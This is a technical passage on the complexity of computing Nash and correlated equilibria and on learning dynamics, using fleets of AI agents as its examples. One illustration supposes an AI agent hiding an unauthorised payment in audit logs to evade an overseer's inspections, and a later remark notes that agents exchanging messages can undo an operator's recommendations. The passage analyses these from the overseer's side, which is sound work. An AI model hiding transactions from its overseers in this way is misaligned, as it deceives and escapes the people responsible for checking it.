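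Deng and colleagues also show that the problem is easy when there are few agents. For ε = 0.9, it is easy with up to ten agents, because fast methods guarantee an ε of 1 − 1/10 with ten. If half the agents may behave arbitrarily, it is easy with up to twenty, because the analyst can assign arbitrary actions to ten of them and solve the remaining game for the other ten. It is unknown where the difficulty begins between these small numbers and the huge ones in the proof.

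The hard games have a fixed number of agents and a growing number of actions. A language model with many possible policies is closer to this case than one with a short list of instructions. If the number of actions is fixed and the number of agents grows, an equilibrium is easier to find when some agents are allowed to play far from their best response. Arieli and Babichenko proved in 2017 that such games have an approximate equilibrium of this kind on a coarse grid of probabilities, and that the grid doesn't need to get finer as agents are added.

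If each agent has two actions and the grid has 21 probabilities, there are 21ⁿ combinations of probabilities to check for *n* agents. The payoff table covers 2ⁿ combinations of actions, and 21ⁿ is about the 4.4th power of 2ⁿ, so the search is polynomial in the size of the table but still infeasible for fifty agents.

Graphical games, in which each agent is affected only by a few neighbours, avoid the huge table, but approximate equilibria can still be hard to find. For games with two actions per agent, Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2, and that finding a well-supported one is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1. For the first kind, the threshold is exactly 1/2, because having each agent choose its action by coin flip guarantees ε = 1/2 with no computation.

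No fast method for such a fleet can therefore guarantee a better result than coin flipping in every game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. This result is the more relevant one for many simple agents, because the problem is hard even when each agent has only a few actions.

The two-action restriction matters because an agent with *s* equally likely actions takes its best one only 1/*s* of the time, so uniform randomising guarantees only 1 − 1/*s*. Deligkas and colleagues had conjectured that some other fast method would achieve 1/2 in graphical games with any number of actions. The many-agent theorem refutes this conjecture if PPAD-ETH holds, because its hard games are graphical games in which all *C* agents are neighbours, with *C* fixed as the number of actions grows.

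### The assumptions behind the lower bounds

The lower bounds rest on different assumptions:

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Two agents need quasi-polynomial time for some fixed ε | PPAD-ETH |
| The exponent must grow like 1/ε² as ε shrinks | PPAD-ETH and PCP-for-PPAD |
| For every fixed ε below 1, some number of agents makes the problem hard | PPAD-ETH |
| Two-action graphical games are hard for every fixed ε below 1/2 | PPAD has no polynomial-time method |

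The *PCP-for-PPAD* conjecture concerns networks of gadgets like those in the proof of PPAD-completeness. It says that for some fixed error, finding suitable numbers is PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gadgets may fail completely. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that if every gadget must work to within a fixed error, the problem is PPAD-complete for errors below 1/6 and easy from 1/6 upwards. They also proved that, for standard gadgets, the fraction in the conjecture can't exceed 1/5 unless all of PPAD is easy.

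An OpenAI preprint from 2026 claims to prove a strong form of the conjecture, in which the network is only slightly longer than the puzzle it encodes. PPAD-ETH describes solving time relative to the puzzle's length, so if the network were the square of that length, the resulting bound for the network would be much weaker. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet independently verified the proof. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) mentions the announcement but still presents its own result as conditional on the conjecture.

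PPAD-ETH is named after the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture about the logic puzzle 3-SAT. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the claimed algorithm counts the solutions of 3-SAT and similar formulas in less than exponential time and polynomial memory. The preprint credited to Claude makes a similar claim.

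OpenAI reported checking its proof with Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but that this bound would still refute ETH. Specialists also have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what OpenAI takes it to mean.

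The outside review had not finished by late October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate ETH, were to lead it with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that nobody independent had yet validated the proof, and that the three reviewers had warned against treating their participation as certification. The summary above Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* says academic experts verified the research, but the article itself describes that verification as still to come.

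Deng and colleagues explain why PPAD-ETH could hold even if both claims are correct. The new algorithms divide the exponent only by powers of its logarithm, and PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of that size. For example, dividing an exponent of 10,000 by its base-2 logarithm reduces 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to about 2⁷⁵⁰. If the same pattern held for all lengths, it would refute ETH but not PPAD-ETH.

Any method for 3-SAT also solves End-of-the-Line, because the statement that a node is an end of a line can be written as a logical formula about as long as the puzzle's two programs. If the time needed to solve 3-SAT fell from about 2ⁿ to about 2 to the power √*n*, PPAD-ETH would therefore be false. The lower bound for two agents would then shrink from quasi-polynomial to polynomial, so it would no longer rule out a fast method. The threshold of 1/2 for two-action graphical games would still hold, because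 it depends only on the assumption that PPAD has no polynomial-time method.

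## Restricting the game or accepting a weaker equilibrium

The lower bounds so far are for Nash equilibria of games whose payoffs can be almost anything. An analyst can try to avoid them by using some regularity in the payoffs or by looking for a weaker kind of equilibrium. A regularity helps only if the real agents' payoffs have it, and some help less than one might expect. Weaker equilibria are often fast to compute even for many agents, but they allow more outcomes, so they predict less.

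### Two agents with opposed interests

A two-agent game is *zero-sum* if one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an AI agent hides an unauthorised payment in one of two logs, and an overseer has time to inspect only one. The agent gains 1 from an undetected payment in log A, 3 from an undetected payment in log B, and nothing if the overseer inspects the right log. The overseer loses whatever the agent gains.

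Let the overseer inspect log A with probability *p*. The agent then expects 1 − *p* from hiding the payment in A and 3*p* from hiding it in B. The overseer wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, so it has to solve this problem:

minimise *v*, subject to *v* ≥ 1 − *p* and *v* ≥ 3*p*

The solution is *p* = 1/4, which limits the agent to 3/4 on average. The agent can solve the corresponding problem of maximizing the average it can guarantee itself. If it uses log A three quarters of the time, it gets 3/4 on average whichever log the overseer inspects. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

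The overseer's problem is a *linear program*, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and the same approach works for every two-agent zero-sum game. As Roughgarden explains, when an agent knows the other's mixed strategy, at least one of its best replies is a single action, so the program needs only one inequality per action. With a thousand logs, it has 1,001 unknowns and about a thousand inequalities. In other games, the second agent tries to raise its own payoff instead of lowering the first agent's, so neither agent's problem can be solved separately.

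Zero-sum equilibria are also unusually informative. Each agent's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of the game, so it doesn't matter which one the agents reach. The overseer's guarantee of 3/4 holds even if the agent behaves irrationally.

With three agents, the zero-sum restriction doesn't make equilibria tractable, because any two-agent game becomes zero-sum if we add a third agent that has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two's. But the method does extend to networks in which every pair of neighbours plays its own zero-sum game. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) note in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard* that Cai and Daskalakis showed equilibria of these polymatrix games are fast to compute.

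### Games with a potential

In the server game, agents that take turns always reach an equilibrium because each move that lowers an agent's cost also lowers a number called the game's *potential*. A server with *k* agents contributes 1 + 2 + … + *k*, and the potential is the sum of the two servers' contributions. When an agent leaves a server with *a* agents for one with *b*, the potential loses *a* and gains *b* + 1, so it changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost.

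| Split | Potential | Cost of the next agent to move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 55 | falls from 10 to 1 |
| 9 and 1 | 46 | falls from 9 to 2 |
| 8 and 2 | 39 | falls from 8 to 3 |
| 7 and 3 | 34 | falls from 7 to 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 31 | falls from 6 to 5 |
| 5 and 5 | 30 | no agent gains by moving |

With fifty agents and any number of servers, the potential starts at no more than 1,275 and falls by at least 1 per move, so the agents settle in fewer than 1,275 moves. This argument only works if they move one at a time. With six agents on one server and four on the other, the potential rises from 31 to 55 if all six switch at once.

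Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has a potential like this one and therefore has a *pure equilibrium*, in which every agent takes a single definite action. Monderer and Shapley later proved that essentially only congestion games have such a potential (cited in *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*, 2011).

The number of moves can still be exponential. If each agent uses several resources and the costs are fifty-digit numbers, each move may lower the potential by only a small amount. Problems of this kind make up the class *PLS* (polynomial local search). In a PLS problem, a fast program scores any candidate solution and either finds a better neighbouring candidate or reports that there is none. A solution must exist because the score can't improve forever.

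Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the local search class PLS. They also showed that, from some starting points, every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Finding an equilibrium that the agents could reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete. An overseer who knows what a fleet of agents is doing now may therefore be unable to compute which equilibrium it will reach, even though improving moves always lead to one.

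How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends heavily on the details of the game. Suppose the agents send data across a network and each link gets slower as more agents use it. If they all share the same origin and destination, a standard method for routing flows finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time. If their origins and destinations differ, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking showed that finding one is PLS-complete, even when delays grow linearly. They also proved that if each agent uses only one resource, as in the server game, the agents reach equilibrium in polynomially many best-response moves.

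Approximation helps more in congestion games than in general games. Chien and Sinclair showed that agents who move only when this cuts their cost by some fixed percentage settle quickly, if they all have the same options and one extra user can't raise a resource's cost too sharply. But *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* shows that finding an approximate equilibrium becomes PLS-complete if using a resource can also bring a benefit.

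*A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) shows that small random changes to the costs also make approximate equilibria fast to find on average, even in the hard cases. Chen and colleagues showed that small random changes almost certainly don't have this effect in two-agent games with arbitrary payoffs.

An analyst could also accept a mixed equilibrium. This cannot make the search harder, because every pure equilibrium also counts as a mixed one. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding any equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. The task is equivalent to finding, very precisely, a point where gradient descent, which lowers a function by repeated small steps downhill, comes to rest. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network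 Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) extended the result to networks whose delays grow linearly.

A fast method for either PPAD or PLS would solve this problem, so the evidence for its hardness is weaker than for a PPAD-complete problem. That evidence is still substantial, because most of the cryptographic evidence for PPAD's hardness applies here too. Finding the end of a line with a rising counter is also a local search that uses the counter as its score, so this task belongs to both classes.

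### Agents that differ little

Suppose fifty copies of a model each decide whether to use a shared server or wait. A copy that waits gets 1/2. A copy that uses the server gets 1 if at most twenty others use it, and 0 otherwise. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which all the copies use the server with the same probability *p*, so the analyst has only one unknown to find. Using the server has a higher expected payoff than waiting when *p* is below its equilibrium value and a lower one when *p* is above it, so the analyst can find *p* by bisection. Halving the interval from 0 to 1 twenty times gives *p*, which is about 0.42, to within a millionth.

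In an anonymous game, agents can have different payoff rules, but each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and how many others take each action. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed how to approximate equilibria of these games. Small changes to the probabilities with which individual agents choose actions barely affect the distribution of the total number taking each action, so the analyst can round every probability to one of a few allowed values. The analyst then needs to guess only how many agents use each value, not which ones.

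With fifty agents, two actions and eleven allowed probabilities, there are about 75 billion such guesses, compared with 10⁵² ways to give each agent its own probability. For each guess, the analyst finds which probabilities are close to a best response for each agent, then tries to assign the agents to the available places, which is a standard problem with a fast solution.

For any fixed ε and number of actions, this method takes polynomial time in the number of agents, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for exponentially small ε when there are at least seven actions. The advantage also disappears when there are many actions. Deng and colleagues showed that even poor approximations are hard to compute, using games with interchangeable agents, which are therefore anonymous.

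### Networks without loops

When a coordinator directs a few agents and each of them directs a few more, the fleet forms a tree if agents affect only those directly above and below them. Approximate equilibria are then fast to find if each agent has few actions. The simplest case is a chain, such as fifty agents with two actions each, where each agent affects only its neighbours and the analyst allows only 21 values for the probability that an agent picks a given action.

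The analyst works along the chain from one end. For example, for each pair of strategies for agents 10 and 11, they record whether the first nine agents can play so that all of the first ten are within ε of their best responses. To fill in one entry, they try each of the 21 strategies for agent 9 and look up the previous table. This takes 21³ = 9,261 checks per agent, or fewer than 500,000 in total, whereas trying every combination would take about 10⁶⁶. At the far end, the analyst picks an entry that works for the last agent and follows the tables back to find everyone else's strategy.

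Ortiz and Irfan gave a method for finding ε-approximate equilibria in tree-shaped polymatrix games. For any fixed number of actions, it takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. Exact equilibria are much harder to compute. Littman, Kearns and Singh published what they believed was a polynomial-time method for trees with two actions per agent, but Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg found that it doesn't always work and that the natural fix takes exponential time.

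Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for tree-shaped polymatrix games with twenty actions per agent, and even for chains with four hundred actions per agent. In earlier hardness proofs, each agent did one operation of a computation, and the network contained loops. In this proof, each agent's mixed strategy stores several numbers, so one agent can carry out a whole stage of the computation and pass the results along.

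An approximate equilibrium is enough for most purposes, so this hardness result is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A more practical difficulty is that the interactions between agents in real fleets rarely form a tree. For example, the method no longer applies if the agents at the bottom of the hierarchy all share one server.

### Agents that want to match each other

In many situations an agent does best by moving in the same direction as the others. In a *supermodular game*, each action is a level on one or more scales, and an agent gains more from raising its own level when others raise theirs. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (2020) lists investment decisions and price competition among its examples.

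Suppose two pricing agents each choose a whole-dollar price from $1 to $10, and each one's best price is $3 plus half the other's, rounded down. If both start at $1 and repeatedly switch to their best prices, they go to $3, $4 and then $5, where they stay. If both start at $10, they go to $8, $7 and then $6, where they stay. The game's lowest equilibrium is both charging $5, and its highest is both charging $6.

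Starting from the lowest prices always leads to an equilibrium, because prices in such a game can then only rise. With fifty agents and a thousand possible prices each, this takes fewer than 50,000 increases. An equilibrium exists by Tarski's theorem, which guarantees that any order-preserving map, meaning one where raising the inputs never lowers an output, has a fixed point, which the map leaves unchanged.

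Climbing is too slow when each action has very many possible levels, such as the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ levels of a 64-bit number. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami et al., 2019) showed that finding the lowest or highest equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Finding any one equilibrium is easier, and the paper proved that it is equivalent to finding any one of Tarski's fixed points. This problem belongs to both PPAD and PLS, but until recently there was little evidence that it was hard.

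Batziou and colleagues supplied such evidence in November 2026. They start from a line with a counter and consider finding its end by binary search. The searcher guesses the node halfway along and uses the counter to check the guess. If it is right, the searcher repeats this process on the second half. If it is wrong, the searcher must find the true midpoint by finding the end of the first half, which requires guessing that half's own midpoint, and so on. The researchers turn these nested guesses into the coordinates of an order-preserving map. They place the possible answers so that no answer is at least as high as another in every coordinate. Order preservation only constrains the map at pairs of points where one is at least as high as the other in every coordinate, so evaluating the map at one possible answer gives no information about the others.

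The conversion itself takes more than polynomial time, so the result needs stronger assumptions than the hardness of PPAD. For a line of 2ⁿ nodes, finding the end must take more than roughly 2 to the power √*n* steps. Several cryptographic assumptions imply this. One is that repeated squaring has no shortcut, combined with an assumption about a standard way to make proofs non-interactive. Under those two assumptions, finding a Tarski fixed point takes quasi-polynomial time. (GPT-6 Astra found a more complicated version of the conversion, which Batziou and colleagues then simplified. It also wrote the proofs in the appendices, for which they take responsibility.)

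The result matters for large groups of agents that set finely graded prices, bids or quantities. There is probably no fast general method for finding an equilibrium among such agents, even though they want to match each other and an equilibrium must exist. If the agents choose from a short list of levels instead, climbing through the levels finds one quickly.

Agents can also want to match each other's actions when those actions have no order, such as when neighbouring agents benefit from using the same data format. In a *network coordination game*, the two agents on each link receive the same payoff from it. The total payoff over all links rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff, so this game has a potential too. Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* shows that finding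 any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is as hard as it is in congestion games.

### Correlated equilibrium

The other option is to keep the game general and accept an equilibrium weaker than Nash. Roughgarden illustrates this with two drivers who meet at a crossing. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Go | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

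If the drivers randomise independently in the same way, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/6. They then crash once in 36 meetings and earn 0 on average. Suppose instead that a traffic light picks one driver at random and shows green to that driver and red to the other. Each driver does best by going on green and stopping on red, because the other sees the opposite colour and obeys it. The drivers never crash, and each earns 1/2 on average.

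The light produces a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. To find such equilibria, let *x* be the probability of each pair of recommendations. The first driver obeys both signals if

- when told to go: *x*(Go, Stop) ≥ 5 × *x*(Go, Go)
- when told to stop: 5 × *x*(Stop, Go) ≥ *x*(Stop, Stop)

The second driver's conditions are the same with the roles reversed. For a general game, there is one condition for each agent *i*, each recommended action *a* and each alternative *b*:

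sum of *x*(*s*) × (*i*'s payoff in *s* − *i*'s payoff if it plays *b* instead) ≥ 0

The sum covers every outcome *s* in which the recommendation to *i* is *a*. These conditions are linear because the unknowns are the probabilities of whole outcomes. A Nash equilibrium also requires the probability of each outcome to be the product of the agents' separate probabilities, and that requirement makes the problem hard.

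If the full payoff table is available, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, including the one that is best or worst by any linear measure. At the crossing, each of the two outcomes where only one driver goes must be at least five times as likely as a crash in any correlated equilibrium, so the probability of a crash is at most 1/11.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so no Nash equilibrium at this crossing has a crash probability above 1/11. For the same reason, an overseer who finds that no correlated equilibrium uses a forbidden action knows that no Nash equilibrium does either. This test is useful because deciding directly whether any Nash equilibrium uses a forbidden action is NP-complete. It cannot show that a Nash equilibrium does use the action, because the action may appear in some correlated equilibrium but in no Nash equilibrium.

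A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is weaker still. An agent must decide whether to follow its recommendations before seeing them, so it compares obeying every time with always playing one fixed action. Suppose the drivers can also pull over, which has a payoff of -0.1 whatever the other does. A signal tells one driver to go and the other to stop 90 per cent of the time, with each driver equally likely to be told to go, and tells both to pull over the other 10 per cent. Each driver's average payoff is 0.44 from obeying, 0 from always stopping, and negative from always going, because of the crashes. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to pull over would do better to stop.

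### Finding one without listing every outcome

For fifty agents with two actions each, a correlated equilibrium has to satisfy only 100 conditions, but they involve 2⁵⁰ unknown probabilities. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way to avoid listing the unknowns, which Jiang and Leyton-Brown later refined. It works as follows:

1. Give a weight to each of the 100 ways to disobey, such as "agent 17 plays B when told A". If there were no correlated equilibrium, the theory of linear programming would guarantee weights that make the weighted total gain from disobeying positive in every outcome.
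2. No such weights exist. For any weights, let each agent randomise so that its weighted switches into each action balance its switches out. If agent 17's weights are 3 for switching from A to B and 1 for switching back, it plays A a quarter of the time, because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. The gains and losses then cancel on average, so in at least one outcome the weighted gain is zero or less.
3. Search for the impossible weights anyway. The *ellipsoid method* keeps a region that would have to contain them and tests its centre. An outcome from step 2 shows that the centre fails and rules out part of the region.
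4. After polynomially many rounds, the region is too small to contain a solution. The outcomes used along the way are enough to prove that no suitable weights exist, which means that some correlated equilibrium uses only those outcomes. A small linear program then finds it.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden named this method "ellipsoid against hope". It requires a fast way to compute an agent's expected payoff when all agents randomise independently, which exists for most of the standard succinct games, including graphical, polymatrix, anonymous and congestion games. The method therefore finds an exact correlated equilibrium in many games whose Nash equilibria are intractable even to approximate.

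### Where weaker equilibria become hard

The method finds a correlated equilibrium but gives no control over which one, and finding the best one in a succinct game is often NP-hard. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave fast methods for finding the best one in anonymous games and in graphical games with tree-like networks, and proved the problem NP-hard for most other kinds they considered. Barman and Ligett later showed that in some succinct games it is NP-hard to find even a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is better than the worst possible. An overseer of a large fleet can therefore compute one correlated equilibrium without learning whether others are much better or much worse.

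The method also needs a list of each agent's actions, which is often unrealistic. An agent that divides a budget among a hundred tools has a continuous range of actions, which cannot be listed but can be described by a few inequalities. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-hard in games with such actions.

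The proof uses a map *f* whose fixed points are hard to find, and two agents that each choose a point in a cube. The first agent earns more the closer its point is to the second's, and the second earns more the closer its point is to where *f* sends the first's. In a Nash equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both choose a fixed point of *f*. A correlated equilibrium can avoid fixed points by spreading its recommendations over a set of points, such as points that *f* maps to one another in a cycle.

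To prevent this, Anagnostides and colleagues replace *f* with a map that moves each point only a small fraction of the way towards its image under *f*. A short cycle of this map stays in a tiny region, and its steps add up to zero because it returns to where it started. Points so close together take nearly the same step, so each step must be almost zero and the points are close to a fixed point of *f*. This change does not always rule out sets more complicated than cycles, so the full proof combines several step sizes at once.

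How hard an equilibrium is to compute depends on how accurate it must be. Applying *f* about 1/ε times, where ε is the allowed error, and recommending the visited points equally often gets around the hard part of the proof, unless ε is too small for the number of points the equilibrium may use. For games with linear payoffs and an explicit list of inequalities, the result is unconditional only when ε is exponentially small. For larger ε, it assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Anagnostides and colleagues credit GPT-6 Astra with the idea of combining step sizes.

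A *Markov game* has several steps, and the agents' actions at each step determine both their immediate payoffs and the state in which they act next. If the game has a last step, an analyst can work backwards from it, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state and using its payoffs as the value of reaching that state when solving the step before. With twenty states and a hundred steps, this means solving 2,000 one-step games. The resulting recommendations for the same state can differ from step to step.

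Many agents instead follow a *stationary* rule, which depends only on the current state. Working backwards then fails because the value of each state depends on what the agents do in other states, and these dependencies can be circular. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of an endless Markov game is PPAD-hard, even approximately for a fixed ε. This holds even for two agents that take turns. When only one agent acts at a time, there is no other action to correlate with its own, so the weaker equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium.

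### How much a correlated equilibrium predicts

Agents could more plausibly reach a correlated equilibrium than a Nash equilibrium, because it is easier to compute. Agents that use no-regret learning even approach coarse correlated equilibria on average without anyone sending recommendations. But Roughgarden warns that every complaint about how little Nash equilibria predict applies more strongly to these equilibria, since there are only more of them. In the server game, any way of choosing at random among the 252 even splits is a correlated equilibrium, so the concept doesn't predict how often any particular agent uses either server. Some conclusions still hold for all the equilibria, such as the limit of 1/11 on crashes and certain bounds on the price of anarchy.

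An operator who sends the recommendations can choose the equilibrium instead of having to predict it, but the recommendations must stay private. If agents share them, each knows what the others are about to do and will obey only if its own recommended action is a best reply. The only recommendations that still work are then pure Nash equilibria. A traffic light still works because one driver going while the other waits is a pure Nash equilibrium. Agents that exchange messages freely could undo correlated equilibria that recommend other combinations of actions.

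## Letting the agents learn and watching where they end up

Agents that adapt to one another might reach a Nash equilibrium without anyone computing it, so an analyst could look for one by running or simulating the agents and seeing where they settle. In two-agent zero-sum games, this works for the agents' average behaviour. In other games, the averages satisfy only a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, and the behaviour itself may cycle or wander indefinitely.

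### Multiplicative weights in matching pennies

*Multiplicative weights* is a standard learning rule. The agent gives every action a weight and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it works out what every action would have earned and updates all the weights:

new weight of action *a* = old weight of *a* × e^(η × payoff of *a* in this round)

The constant η determines how strongly the agent reacts. (This is the version that Roughgarden calls exponential weights.)

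Suppose both agents in matching pennies use this rule with η = 1 and can see each other's probabilities. The first agent, which wins when the coins match, starts by showing heads 50 per cent of the time, and the second 60 per cent. Heads would earn the first agent 0.6 on average and tails 0.4, so it multiplies its weight on heads by e^0.6 = 1.82 and its weight on tails by e^0.4 = 1.49. Its probability of heads rises to 1.82/(1.82 + 1.49), or 0.55. The second agent would earn 0.5 on average from either choice, so its probability of heads stays at 0.6. In the next round, the first agent shows heads more often than tails, so the second starts to move towards tails.

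| Round | First agent's probability of heads | Second agent's probability of heads | First agent's average so far | Second agent's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The agents' probabilities circle the equilibrium, where both are 0.5, and each loop is wider than the last. Meanwhile, the average of each probability over time gets closer to 0.5.

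The update rule explains why. In each round, the logarithm of the ratio between the first agent's two weights changes by the difference between its payoffs from heads and tails. That difference depends only on how far the second agent leans towards heads, so the logarithm is a running total of the second agent's leanings. The total keeps returning to zero as play circles. The loops widen, but more slowly than the number of rounds grows, so the average leaning shrinks towards zero.

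With a smaller η, the loops widen more slowly. In the limit, where the agents adjust continuously, the loops don't widen and the agents repeat the same loop forever. Researchers call this limit the *replicator dynamics* and also use it as a model of evolution.

### From low regret to equilibrium

An agent's *regret* is the average payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight, minus the agent's own average payoff. Learning is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other agents do. With *s* actions, *T* rounds and a suitable η, multiplicative weights guarantees

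regret ≤ √(ln *s* / 2*T*)

An agent with two actions needs 139 rounds to bring this bound down to 0.05, and an agent with a thousand actions needs 1,382.

In a two-agent zero-sum game, low regret turns the averages into an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each agent's regret is at most 0.05 and the first agent has earned *v* per round. No fixed action would have earned the first agent more than *v* + 0.05 against the second agent's average strategy. In the same way, no fixed action of the second agent would have held the first below *v* − 0.05 on average. If both agents now play their average strategies, the first earns between *v* − 0.05 and *v* + 0.05, and neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching. (Matching pennies counts as zero-sum here because the two payoffs always add up to 1, and subtracting 1/2 from each makes the sum zero.)

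In other games, the joint record of play is used instead of each agent's separate average. A mediator could pick a past round at random and recommend to each agent the action it took then. An agent that follows the recommendation, as the others do, expects to earn its average payoff over the record. If it always played one fixed action instead, it would expect to earn what that action would have averaged against the others' past play. The agent's regret is the most it could gain by switching to a fixed action. If no agent's regret exceeds 0.05, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.05.

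This argument works for any number of agents. Fifty agents with two actions each also need only 139 rounds, provided each learns after every round what both its actions would have earned on average. But the same agents may need to exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of agents to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Averaging each driver's choices separately loses the coordination between them. Suppose that at the crossing the first driver went and the second stopped in half the rounds, and they swapped in the other half. Each earned 1/2 on average, while always stopping would have earned 0 and always going −2, so neither has any regret. If each driver instead went half the time independently of the other, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings and earn −1 each on average, and either would gain by always stopping.

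Guarantees about averages also don't describe what happens on a given day. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) points out that play can cycle, diverge or be chaotic while its averages converge. In two-agent zero-sum games, modified learning rules can make the play itself converge. One of them, optimistic mirror descent, treats the latest round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's, which reduces the cycling. An overseer worried about a shared server's busiest hour needs this kind of convergence, because load can peak severely even when the average is good.

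### Learning rules that never arrive

In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, each agent plays a best response to how often the other has chosen each action so far. George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria of zero-sum games, and two years later Julia Robinson proved that average payoffs in those games converge to the game's value. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per agent in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

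In one version of his game, both agents choose rock, paper or scissors. The first scores 1 if the choices match, and the second scores 1 if its choice beats the first's. Otherwise they score 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose both start with rock and change only when another action looks strictly better. They play:

- rock against rock for 1 round
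- rock against paper for 2 rounds
- paper against paper for 4 rounds
- paper against scissors for 7 rounds
- scissors against scissors for 12 rounds
- scissors against rock for 19 rounds

Then the cycle starts again. Each new phase has to outweigh a longer history, so the phases keep getting longer, eventually by about 47 per cent each time. The latest phases always make up a large share of the record, so even the averages never settle. Exactly one agent scores in every round of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, more than the 2/3 they would earn at the equilibrium.

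Shapley's example applies to one learning rule, but Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that certain classes of uncoupled dynamics, in which agents adjust without knowing each other's payoffs, can't lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. An agent without this knowledge can't tell apart games that differ only in the others' payoffs, so its adjustments have to suit all those games at once.

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction on what agents know. They allowed any rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the current strategies alone determine what happens next. The rule may use every agent's payoffs and doesn't have to move agents towards higher payoffs. They proved that for a particular game with three actions per agent, no such rule converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point.

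The equilibria of this game form a closed ring, while the set of all possible strategies is a solid region with no hole. A rule that drew every starting point steadily onto the ring would have to shrink the solid region onto it without tearing, which is impossible. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere. The same argument applies to ε-approximate equilibria for ε up to about 0.09. For smaller ε, it also applies to all games whose payoffs are close enough to those of this one.

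Randomness is one way around the theorem. According to Milionis and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell found a randomized uncoupled rule in 2006 that almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of convergence. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note that the trivial rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it reaches an equilibrium from every start in every game. In games without exact coincidences among the payoffs, which are almost all games, this rule satisfies even the strict definition.

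A rule that moves agents straight to an equilibrium is useless as a model of learning, because the agents have to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues made this objection precise. One step of the rule gives a direction, and therefore a line with an equilibrium on it. They showed that with two agents, finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. A fast way to compute even one step would therefore give a fast way to find equilibria and to solve every problem in PPAD.

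They conjecture that the same is true of every rule, meaning that if agents could compute each step quickly and always reached equilibrium in the end, all of PPAD would be easy. This is hard to prove because the rule could take exponentially many steps, in which case following it wouldn't be a fast method. Biggar and colleagues proved a weaker result for rules with a score that is also quick to compute and improves at every step until the agents reach equilibrium. Such a rule would turn finding an equilibrium into a local search and place all of PPAD inside PLS, which most researchers doubt.

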